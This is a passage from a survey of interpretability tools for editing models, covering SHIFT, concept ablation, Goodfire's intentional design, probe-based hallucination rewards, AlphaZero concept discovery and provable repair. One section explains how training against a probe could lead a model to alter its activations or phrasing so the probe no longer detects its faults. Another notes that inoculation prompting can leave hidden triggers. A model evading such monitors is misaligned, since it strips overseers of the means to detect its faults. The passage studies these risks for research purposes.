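| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
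| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, accuracy within them can also be calculated from the first two columns. The original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses and 25% of the time on the other two groups. After SHIFT, it was right about 93% and 85% of the time. As with the marker on the scans, a test on the original kind of data would have shown only the loss of about 7 points.

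SHIFT was compared with a method that used balanced data to find the 55 features most responsible for guessing gender. SHIFT did as well overall and better on the worst group. The researchers also planned to try SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could understand almost none of them.

Further training on the biased data did not bring the gender association back through other features, although retraining can do this in an additive model. This suggests that the remaining features carried too little information about gender to be useful.

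Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a misleading signal without knowing in advance what it is. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because the people who judged the features had also built the dataset around gender. A reviewer who didn't suspect gender would still see features for female-associated language on the list, but might not recognise all 55 as irrelevant.

### Replacing the person with a program

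Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the procedure with a language model as the judge. They used Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and added a second dataset of product reviews. Switching off the selected features again made biased classifiers more accurate. Marks and colleagues had used many autoencoders throughout the network, but with newer designs a single one was enough.

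They score each correction by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

S = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

The best possible accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. On this scale, the original SHIFT result without further training is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes a version without a judge. It trains a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to detect the misleading attribute, then switches off the features that contribute most to the probe's output. This takes less work, but someone must first name the attribute, which SHIFT was meant to avoid.

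This automated score proved a poor guide to quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, applied it to a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. The average score was 0.17 with 10 features switched off and 0.35 with 500. Chanin also tracked the score for four autoencoders during training. With 500 features off, it fell as training went on, so a barely trained autoencoder scored higher than a finished one. With 10 features off, it fell for two of the four.

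Chanin then trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to check how well each autoencoder had recovered them. When the test switched off many features, the autoencoders that had recovered the true features best tended to score lowest.

These results show that successfully removing a bias is weak evidence that an autoencoder has separated concepts cleanly. An expert who needs to remove gender and keep everything else depends on that separation. The results don't refute the original experiment, in which people chose the features and the classifier improved.

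### Formatting habits in hospital notes

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) apply a similar idea during training. Their models use discharge notes from intensive care patients to predict who will die within 30 days. Such models can pick up on templates, separators and standard phrases that reflect a hospital's paperwork more than a patient's condition.

The researchers trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on 200,000 notes. A language model read the ten passages that activated each feature most and labelled it, and repeated this three times. A feature went on the suppression list only if all three labels classed it as an artefact of formatting or of removing patients' names, and as unrelated to mortality. During training, the method subtracts every listed feature from the activations at one layer:

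h′ = h − Σ zⱼ vⱼ

Here zⱼ is the activity of unwanted feature j and vⱼ is its direction. The layers after this point then learn to predict deaths without those features. The layers before it stay frozen, so the features keep their meaning. Subtracting features one by one also preserves anything in h that the autoencoder could not reproduce.

The data cover 49,832 notes, with about 1,830 deaths. The table gives the AUC for two language models, using the same layer and the same type of autoencoder.

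| Training | ClinicalBERT | Clinical-Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.832 | 0.867 |
| Artefacts deleted from the text first | 0.855 | 0.857 |
| Artefact features suppressed | 0.858 | 0.874 |

These are the method's best results for each model. Suppression raised the AUC in five of the eight main combinations of model, layer and autoencoder, and lowered it slightly in the other three. For ClinicalBERT, deleting the artefacts from the text worked almost as well. As a check, the researchers suppressed an equal number of features related to mortality. This made predictions worse, so the labels separate useful features from less useful ones to some extent.

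The method is meant to help a model work in places with different paperwork, but all of the notes came from one hospital system, so these data can't test that. If anything, an improvement at the same hospital is surprising, because the formatting there still has whatever predictive value it had in training. Mu and Chen suggest testing at other institutions and having clinicians review the labels.

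### Hiding a concept during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also keeps a model from using a concept during training, but the finished model can still represent it. The developer chooses one or more directions that represent the concept, for example by reading the labels of an autoencoder's features. During training, the method projects those directions out of both the activations and the training signal that flows back through the network. The same projection removes an artefact direction from an image classifier's activations. Since the model can't use the concept to reduce its loss, it should learn to fit the data another way. The developer stops the projection after training.

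Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested this method against several others in nine experiments with five families of language models. In each, the training data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. They wanted it to answer in French without becoming harmful on other subjects, as models can after training on bad advice about one topic.

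On average, concept ablation achieved a worse balance between the two traits than the best methods, but a better one than penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The results varied a lot between experiments, and the uncertainty ranges were wide. The comparison also comes from a rival team, since Riché and colleagues were testing concept ablation against their own methods.

The stronger methods supply the unwanted trait during training. One of them, *preventative steering*, adds a direction to the model's activations that makes it express the trait, and removes that direction after training. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes how to find the direction. Researchers have a language model answer questions with and without the trait, then subtract the average activations without it from the average activations with it. *Inoculation prompting* gets the same effect with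 an instruction to behave badly, which the developer drops after training. Riché and colleagues propose training a small add-on network to produce the trait, attaching it while the model learns the task, and then discarding it.

In each case, something else is already producing the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. A drawback of inoculation prompting is that the model can still learn the bad behaviour but show it only under certain conditions. Prompts that share keywords with the original instruction, or even negate it, can then bring the behaviour back. The simplest version of the add-on network left fewer and weaker triggers of this kind.

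### Choosing what to learn from a training example

In February 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, proposed giving people this kind of choice over every training example, an approach it called *intentional design* in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The company had argued earlier, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, that developers have little insight into what an update changes inside a model. Its example was a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot extremely flattering. Before release, expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed "off", but they had no tool for tracing that impression to a cause.

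Training adjusts a model in small steps, each based on a *gradient*, a list of how fast the loss would change with each number in the network. Goodfire splits a gradient into labelled parts using a sparse autoencoder. The score for feature j is

scoreⱼ = average over tokens of fⱼ (vⱼ · g)

where fⱼ is the feature's activity, vⱼ its direction and g the gradient with respect to the activations. A feature scores highly if it is active in the text and a change along its direction would affect the loss.

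Goodfire's example is a text in which the model does basic maths while speaking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve its maths and also teach it to talk like a pirate all the time. The labelled features include pirate speech, as well as encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So", which also have little to do with maths. A user could ask for the model to stop talking like a pirate, and a program could match this request to the labels and block the corresponding part of the update. A language model following a written set of principles could also make this choice for every example. Goodfire suggests that developers might even reverse the pirate part of the update, so that training on the text teaches the model to avoid pirate speech.

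The essay doesn't describe the algorithm that would block only the chosen part, or report a measurement for the pirate example. Goodfire acknowledges that a developer could solve this problem in other ways, such as rewriting the maths solutions in ordinary English. Intentional design would be more useful where nobody has noticed the unwanted trait, or where it is hard to write data without it.

### Why deleting part of the gradient fails

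According to Goodfire, projecting the direction for pirate speech out of every gradient blocks it only temporarily, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's tendency to speak like a pirate is a score, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, where a₁ is the activation of the feature labelled "pirate speech" and a₂ is the activation for something that often accompanies it, such as words about ships. On the training text, a₁ is 0.8, a₂ is 0.6, and the target score is 1. Both weights start at 0.

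| Training | Final weights | Score on the same text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| Pirate direction deleted from every gradient | (0, 1.67) | 1 |
| Score of 1 supplied during training, then removed | (0, 0) | 0 |

When the developer deletes the pirate direction, the first weight stays fixed, but the second keeps growing until it produces the full score by itself. Each training step makes only 36% as much progress as before, so a developer who checks early might think the method has worked. If the training setup supplies the score instead, there is no error left to correct, and the model learns nothing about pirates.

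Deleting the direction would succeed if the second activation were 0, because then nothing else could carry the pirate style. The method therefore depends on the labelled directions covering the whole concept, as does concept ablation fine-tuning. In the invented model, hiding the first activation also leads to final weights of (0, 1.67). Goodfire nevertheless lists concept ablation and preventative steering among the methods that inspired its work.

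Goodfire's general rule is not to "fight" gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Experiments by Riché and colleagues fit this rule, because the methods that supplied the trait did better on average than the one that hid it. But the hidden triggers left by inoculation prompting show that a model under less pressure to learn a trait can still learn part of it.

### Does training with these tools spoil them as a check?

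Some researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent test of a finished model, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Intentional design could undermine this test. If developers train a model until an interpretability tool no longer finds a problem, the tool's result is no longer independent evidence, just as a model's score on held-out data means little after it has trained on those data.

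Suppose a probe detects when a model is making something up, and training penalises the model each time the probe fires. The penalty can fall because the model makes things up less often, or because its activations change so that the probe no longer detects when it does. In the second case, the fault remains and the developers can no longer use the probe to find it. Goodfire accepts that simple versions of this training fail in this way.

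One of Goodfire's answers is to use different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to run at every step, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A final test happens once, so it can use slower tools that need more compute, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools so far rest on similar assumptions about how networks store concepts, so a change that hides a concept from one of them might hide it from the rest. It also describes all of its solutions as hypothetical until developers have tested them extensively.

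Even with separate tools, developers whose model fails the final test will presumably change the training and test again. Each round reveals some information about the test, and after enough rounds they may have selected a model that passes but isn't sound. Keeping the tools separate would slow this down, but someone would also have to limit how often developers could use the final test.

The other option is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the new model's text, and the probe examines the copy's activations. The new model can affect those activations only through the text it writes, so it can't evade the probe by changing its own activations. It could still learn phrases that mislead the probe.

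### A test on hallucinations

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, a paper from Goodfire, tried the frozen copy on *hallucinations*, false claims that a language model presents as fact. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion weights, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A larger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checked a sample of claims and corrections. The researchers used its verdicts to train four probes, which

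- find the factual claims in an answer,
- estimate whether each claim is false,
- grade corrections, and
- grade retractions.

The probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94. When they flag a claim, the model writes a response that keeps, corrects or retracts it. The last two probes grade this response, and the grade is used as a reward in training. Grading a response this way cost about a ninetieth as much as grading it with Gemini. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary of the paper, puts the cost of training at about $2,500 for 360 steps. With Gemini as the judge, the same money would have paid for three to five steps.

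On 999 new questions, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model and did no worse on standard benchmarks. The table shows how much each source contributed to this reduction, as a share of the original model's hallucinations.

| Source of the reduction | Size |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10% |
| Corrections inserted in an answer improve the text that follows | 35% |
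| Corrections and retractions fix individual claims | 12.5% |

If the original model made 1,000 false claims, training alone would therefore prevent about 100. The rest of the improvement requires the probes to keep running whenever someone uses the model. The 58% also comes from the version that uses the most computation, which writes 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and keeps the one the probes rate highest. Even without the new training, inserted corrections reduced the original model's later false claims by 24.9%.

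The probes detected hallucinations equally well from the trained model's own activations. This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that any training with a probe makes the probe useless. But the evidence covers only one behaviour in one model, and it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result. A model trained for longer, or one that could gain more by misleading the probe, might behave differently.

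The experiment also tests something narrower than the pirate example. It uses an ordinary reward and probes that researchers trained for a known purpose, and it doesn't split gradients into labelled features or let anyone choose among them. Goodfire presents the experiment as a first demonstration of intentional design, but it doesn't show whether the more ambitious part works.

### How far to trust the labels

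A person who chooses among features assumes that each label describes its feature correctly and that the list of features is complete. Researchers have no known correct labels against which to check the first assumption. Chanin's artificial activations have known features but no words attached to them, so they can't be used to test labels. Instead, researchers usually check whether two judges agree.

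Karvonen and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare their language-model judge with human ratings of 60 features. After they adjusted the judge's instructions, kappa was 0.44 for whether a feature related to gender and 0.58 for whether it related to profession. The judge often missed connections that people saw. In SHIFT, missing a feature's connection to the profession would mean switching off something the classifier needs. *SAEBench* reports more favourable results, with both people and a language model confirming that the features its probes selected matched the intended concepts.

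In the hospital study, the three rounds of labelling agreed on whether a feature was an artefact in 88% to 93% of cases. This measures consistency, not accuracy. The same language model read the same ten passages in each round, so it could easily repeat a mistake. If each round had instead made independent mistakes 10% of the time, all three would be wrong together on only one feature in 1,000. The ten passages were also each feature's strongest examples, which may misrepresent a feature that responds to something else when weakly active.

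Even an accurate label may not be enough to decide whether the model should use a feature. In the hospital model, one of the features that most lowered the predicted risk of death is labelled "discharge mentions", which could reflect recovery or merely a style of writing. Another feature, for palliative care, raises the predicted risk. This makes medical sense, but the feature partly reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient is dying, much as surgical ink reflects a suspicion of skin cancer. Whether the model should use it depends on whether the prediction is meant to inform that judgement.

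The evidence that the lists are incomplete is clearer. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the unexplained part ε(x) accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in activations. Removing it from the network's main pathway severely disrupted the model, so it contained information the model needed. No one can label this part or judge whether it is relevant. Mu and Chen leave it in place to protect medical information, which also keeps any formatting artefacts it contains.

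A single concept can also be spread over several features. In one of Chanin's tests, a probe used an autoencoder's features to identify attributes such as a text's language or a person's profession. It was right 72.2% of the time with one feature and 85.2% with five. An expert who switches off a feature labelled "nurse" may therefore leave much of the concept in the model. Further training could then strengthen what remains, as it strengthened the second weight in the pirate example.

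Comparing autoencoders doesn't yet solve these problems, because the available tests often don't show which of two similar ones is better. Chanin trained four variants three times each, changing only the random seed. On several common measures, a different variant scored best each time. The most dependable test used probes on 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but even that didn't reliably separate similar designs.

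Labels can also go out of date, because they describe a feature as it was when someone studied it, and training changes the model. Goodfire lists this drift among the hardest problems for intentional design. Mu and Chen avoid it by freezing the layers that produce the features. A developer who wants to guide the training of a whole model can't do that, and would have to keep checking whether the feature labeled "pirate speech" still represents pirate speech.

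## When the surprising pattern may be a discovery

An expert who understands exactly what a feature represents can still be wrong to remove it. A pattern may look odd only because nobody has noticed it before, and finding such patterns is one of the main reasons to train a model. The mistake is also hard to notice later, because once the expert deletes the pattern, the model's predictions agree with what experts already believe and nobody has a reason to investigate.

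### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

In chess, a machine has learned things that experts don't know. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and plays better than any person. Some of what it learned is familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although its training included no human games.

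Other knowledge may be harder to recognise. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store familiar concepts in a form the test didn't detect.

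Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people could learn but didn't already know. They used three steps:

1. *Find a candidate.* AlphaZero compares possible continuations before it moves. The researchers looked for a direction v in its activations a such that v · a is higher along the continuation it prefers than along a worse one. They favoured directions that use few of the numbers in a.
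2. *Test whether it can be taught.* They trained another, weaker AI player on positions that illustrate the concept. If this didn't help it find AlphaZero's moves in new positions, they discarded the concept.
3. *Test whether it is new.* They compared the concept with the activations that human games produce, and kept it only if AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better.

To illustrate the third step, suppose human games vary only in the first two of three activations, while AlphaZero's games vary in all three. A concept with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) then has a large third component, 0.8, that no combination of patterns from human games can reproduce.

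The researchers then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player received 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The counts in the last column match the percentages if all three phases had the same number of puzzles.

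| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

On these counts, the group solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 after, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve one time in 16.

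The study also had no control group. The players may have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or because they learned to distrust the obvious move, without grasping any particular concept. A second group that saw unrelated AlphaZero moves between the two tests could have helped separate these explanations. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept.

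Solving a puzzle meant finding AlphaZero's move, so the scores don't show directly that the players got stronger. Still, anyone who doubts a strange chess move can play on from the position many times and count the wins, whereas a hospital can't replay a patient's illness with a different treatment.

### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire and another company, Prima Mente, claimed a medical discovery. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, trained on DNA sequences and *methylation*, chemical marks that affect which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the companies investigated what the classifier relied on.

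Researchers split the activations of Pleiades into features with a sparse autoencoder and measured how much each feature affected the Alzheimer's diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease. A reviewer who relied on those studies could easily have judged the nine features irrelevant and switched them off.

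The researchers instead tested fragment length separately. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 possible inputs. They resampled the training data 100 times, kept the 11 inputs that were selected in at least 90 of those rounds, and used them in a logistic regression. This simple model uses measured lengths, so its result doesn't depend on whether anyone labelled the nine features correctly.

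The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The test data came from 25 people in a separate group, OPTIMA, who differed mainly in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. The researchers built similar models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

| Inputs | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
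|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but the lower end of its interval is only 0.56. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap widely, so 25 people are too few to show that length is the better signal.

The pattern could also come from how people collected the data. White blood cells break down while a sample waits for processing and release long pieces of DNA. If staff had processed patients' samples sooner or later than those of healthy volunteers, fragment length would differ between the groups even if the disease had no effect on it. The researchers reduced this risk by replacing each person's measurements with rankings across the 354 regions. This removes an effect that shifts every region equally, but not one that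 changes some regions more than others.

The result on the second group makes it less likely that the pattern was an accident of the first, but a difference in handling present in both groups could still explain it. The researchers also tried their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing. They take this as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's, but the same result could occur if the classifier simply didn't work on a third dataset.

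Goodfire warns that interpretability shows which features drive a prediction, but not whether they reflect biology or data collection. There is no sign yet of independent confirmation. On its page about the project with Prima Mente, Goodfire qualifies the project's medical promise with "if validated" and says that experimental validation is under way. A list of Goodfire's research up to 11 June 2026 includes no follow-up.

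The chess and Alzheimer's projects are also partly connected. Thomas McGrath, one of the AlphaZero researchers, later joined Goodfire, which presents both projects as examples of learning from models.

### A false ranking that more data did not correct

Nobody yet knows whether the Alzheimer's pattern is real. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies how such errors persist, using a simulation with a known right answer. A program searches for the best combination of five adjustable quantities, much as an automated laboratory might search for a new material. It observes 32 combinations, then chooses ten more in each of 30 rounds, 332 in all.

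Region A is broad and easy to find, and its true value averages 0.67. Region B is narrow and remote, but better, with an average of 0.73. The program chooses experiments where its current predictions suggest an improvement. It finds A early, gets good results there and tends to test nearby combinations. Without enough results from B, its prediction for B stays too low, so it rarely chooses experiments there. Its predictions stabilize with A still ranked above B.

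A steady prediction is therefore no evidence that an odd pattern is true. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a simpler case, in which every training step contains the same error b:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇L(θₜ) + b)

Here θₜ is the model's weight after t steps, η is the step size, and ∇L is the gradient of the correct loss. Suppose the right weight is 3, the gradient is θ − 3, the constant error b is 1, and η is 0.5. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. It changes less with every step but never reaches 3. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many steps, but a constant error doesn't.

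The same thing happened in a language model that Zhang and colleagues trained on maths problems. They multiplied the answer to every problem involving percentages or fractions by 1.25. The training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007, while accuracy on these problems fell from 67% to 6%.

To correct the ranking of A and B, the researchers added a few true observations to the 332 and refitted the model. They chose these at random or from the area around B. As an upper limit, they also tried starting at the exact centre of B, which a real researcher wouldn't know. The table shows in how many of 19 runs the model then ranked B first.

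| New observations | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Around B | 13 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Starting at the centre of B | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Random observations fail because they almost never land near B. If a region spans a fifth of the range of each of the five quantities, it fills 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of the space. The chance that at least one of ten random observations lands in it is about 0.3%.

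For each run, the researchers also created a second version of the simulated world that had the same 332 observations, but where A really was better than B. In that version, none of the added observations made the model reverse its ranking. The two worlds had identical data before those observations were added, so no analysis of the model or its training data could have shown which ranking was right without new observations.

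The 19 out of 19 is not a detection rate, because Zhang and colleagues started with 20 runs and kept only those in which the program still preferred A and had found nothing better. They also already knew which two regions to compare. The correction improved the ranking but not the model's average error over the whole space. In one run, the model switched to B after one observation, went back to A after two, and returned to B after five.

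### Separating the right evidence from extra training

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and put a small marker on every picture of a car during part of the training. They then added the marker to 9,000 test pictures of other things. The network's answer changed for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% for the same network before it was trained on the marked pictures.

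They corrected the network with counterexamples. Half were pictures of cars without the marker, and half were pictures of other things with the marker added and the right label. Any further training might have weakened the association somewhat, so they also trained a control on the same pictures and labels, but without the markers. The table shows how many percentage points each correction took off the 33.5%.

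| Pictures used | Counterexamples | Same pictures without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 8.7 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 7.8 |

Extra training alone helped a little, but only the counterexamples helped more as the number of pictures grew. Without the control, a researcher would have credited the markers with all 23.4 points at 50 pictures, when about 8.7 came from training unrelated to them.

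After the correction with 50 pictures, the marker still changed about 10% of answers. Accuracy on clean pictures of cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%, though the clean cars in the training set probably caused some of that. The same training didn't evidently harm a network that had never learned the association. As with the ranking, the researchers knew about the error before they started, so the experiment doesn't show how to find one.

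### What makes an expert's evidence better

An expert's evidence should outweigh the training data if, like the observations around B, it provides information that the training data lack. The expert's confidence isn't enough, since a model's predictions can be confident too.

Randomised trials usually provide the best evidence about what a treatment does. Random assignment keeps sicker or more alert patients from ending up mostly in one group. Hospital records lack this safeguard, as the asthma pattern showed. But a trial covers only the patients it enrolled and the outcomes it measured, and it would be unethical to run one that made asthma patients wait for treatment.

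When a trial is impossible, experts often argue from how something works, as with groundwater in the earthquake model. They can usually infer the direction of an effect from its mechanism, but not its size, and another factor such as soil type can outweigh it. Experts can also easily invent a mechanism after seeing the pattern. For example, the low predicted risk in pneumonia patients over 100 had two plausible explanations.

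The Alzheimer's study shows how a mechanism can seem to support more than it does. Pleiades represents certain fragment lengths differently from the rest. One of these is about 167 base pairs (the units of DNA length), the amount of DNA wrapped around one protein spool plus the link to the next. This suggests the model has learned something real about how cells package DNA, but it doesn't show that Alzheimer's changes the packaging.

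Testing the pattern on data from another source is a more direct check, but only if that source doesn't share the suspected fault. Hospitals with the same routine might share it. So a small dataset chosen because it lacks the suspected link can be more useful than a large one that has it.

Professional consensus summarises these other kinds of evidence, so it is only as strong as that evidence. It can also change, as the advice on aspirin did. An override is better justified when experts have evidence against the pattern than when they have never studied it. Doctors had good reasons to consider asthma dangerous in pneumonia patients. But Goodfire reports that nobody had systematically explored fragment length in Alzheimer's, so the pattern's absence from the literature is only weak evidence against it.

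### When experts disagree

Experts may disagree with one another, or even with their own earlier judgement. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some business proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one.

These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, and a business proposal has no correct score to compare them with. The result can't show how consistently a doctor would judge a risk curve, but it is a reason not to treat one expert's approval on one day as a fixed standard. Asking the same expert again later, without showing them their first answer, would take little effort.

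Lin and colleagues argue that disagreement can reflect different but reasonable standards, and that a system should sometimes represent several views instead of forcing them into one. This fits the disagreement among data scientists about whether a loan model should penalise people with no debts. They could accept the same facts and still want different curves, so someone with the authority to set lending policy has to decide.

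It fits less well when the dispute is about a fact, such as whether people over 100 are more likely to survive pneumonia than slightly younger patients. If two doctors disagree about this, averaging the curves they prefer produces a third curve that neither has evidence for. It helps to ask what they think is true separately from which mistake they think would do more harm, because only new evidence can settle the first question.

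### A procedure for a contested pattern

None of these studies tests a complete procedure for deciding whether to keep a surprising pattern, but together they suggest one. The first step is to write down the best explanation if the pattern is real and the best explanation if it is an artifact. For fragment length, the first might be that Alzheimer's changes how cells die or how their DNA breaks up, and the second that people handled the patients' samples differently.

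Next, someone has to find a case where the two explanations predict different results. For example, staff who don't know the diagnoses could store and process samples from patients and healthy people together, all in the same way. The pattern should persist if the disease causes it and disappear if handling does. Another blood study with the same routine wouldn't help, because both explanations predict that the pattern will appear again.

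Bayes' rule shows why the choice of test matters:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the pattern is real) / P(result if it is an artefact)

If both explanations make a result equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many people take part. Suppose an expert gives the pattern a 20% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 4. In the blinded test, the pattern would appear 80% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If it appears, the odds rise eightfold to 2 to 1, or 67%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 5%. Experts should agree on these predictions before they see the result, because an unwelcome result is easy to explain away afterwards.

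Such a test can take years, and a hospital may need to use the model in the meantime. The interim choice depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that the pattern is real, keeping it has the lower expected cost when

p > cost of keeping a false pattern / (cost of keeping a false pattern + cost of deleting a true one)

Suppose sending home a patient who needed care is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. If a surprising pattern lowers the predicted risk, keeping it by mistake sends sick people home, so the hospital should keep it only if p is above 20/21, or about 95%. If the pattern raises the predicted risk, keeping it by mistake only causes extra admissions, so the hospital should keep it if p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If p is 67%, the hospital should remove a pattern that lowers the predicted risk but keep one that raises it.

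Mistakes have different consequences for other users, such as the insurer in the asthma example. In research, acting on a false pattern mostly wastes laboratory time, so even an unlikely pattern can be worth testing. Goodfire recommends using interpretability to choose which hypotheses to test first.

The interim setting should be easy to reverse. The hospital can keep an edit history like GAM Changer's and add to each note what result would lead it to restore the original curve. It can also run the unedited model in the background, without showing doctors that model's predictions, and record where the two versions disagree.

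A hospital that undoes an edit can restore the model's original curve, but it will still lack the evidence it didn't collect while the edit was in use. If an edited model leads doctors to admit every patient in some group, the new records can't show what would have happened to those patients at home. Before using the edit, the hospital should decide where to get that evidence, such as from older records or from hospitals with different admission rules.

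## Checking that a correction worked

An edited model may get many examples right and still fail on the next one. For some networks, a mathematical proof can rule this out. In *provable repair*, a program changes a network's weights and proves that the new network meets a stated requirement. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) on ACAS Xu, a system that gives aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions.

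Researchers have compressed the system's multi-gigabyte lookup tables into small neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a set of 45, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and picks one of five turn advisories. Researchers have also written ten safety requirements for these networks. One network broke the eighth, which permits only two of the advisories in a certain range of situations.

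### How a repair becomes a linear programme

Writing the requirement as a set of equations and solving for the weights quickly becomes infeasible. Each unit in these networks passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into 0, so the output consists of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper. Changing a weight tilts the pieces and moves the folds, which makes the effect on the output hard to calculate in advance.

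Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by keeping two copies of the network. The first keeps its original weights and determines only which units are on. The second calculates the output using the first copy's on-off pattern. If the program changes one layer of the second copy, the folds stay where they are, and the output for any input changes in proportion to the change in the weights.

In their example, a tiny network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. If a and b are changes to two of its weights, the new outputs are

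N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b

Suppose the first output must lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. Finding the smallest changes that satisfy such limits is a *linear programme*, a standard problem that existing software solves efficiently. Here the answer is a = 0.6 and b ≈ 1.13, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. If no change to the chosen layer can satisfy the limits, the software proves that none exists.

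The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, because if the output is within the limits at every corner of a flat piece, it is within them everywhere on that piece. Suppose the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The network has a fold at 1, so the program only has to check 0.5, 1.5 and both sides of the fold. Setting a = −0.2 and b = 0 gives −0.4 at 0.5, −0.8 at 1 and −0.7 at 1.5, so the output stays within the limits over the whole range.

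The check has to cover both sides of a boundary because the repaired pieces may no longer meet there. After the first repair above, the output is −1.6 for inputs just below 1 and about −0.47 for inputs just above it, so a tiny change in the input can cause a large jump in the output. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a repair that needs no second copy of the network, so the result is still an ordinary network of this kind, whose output can't jump.

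### What the repair did to the aircraft network

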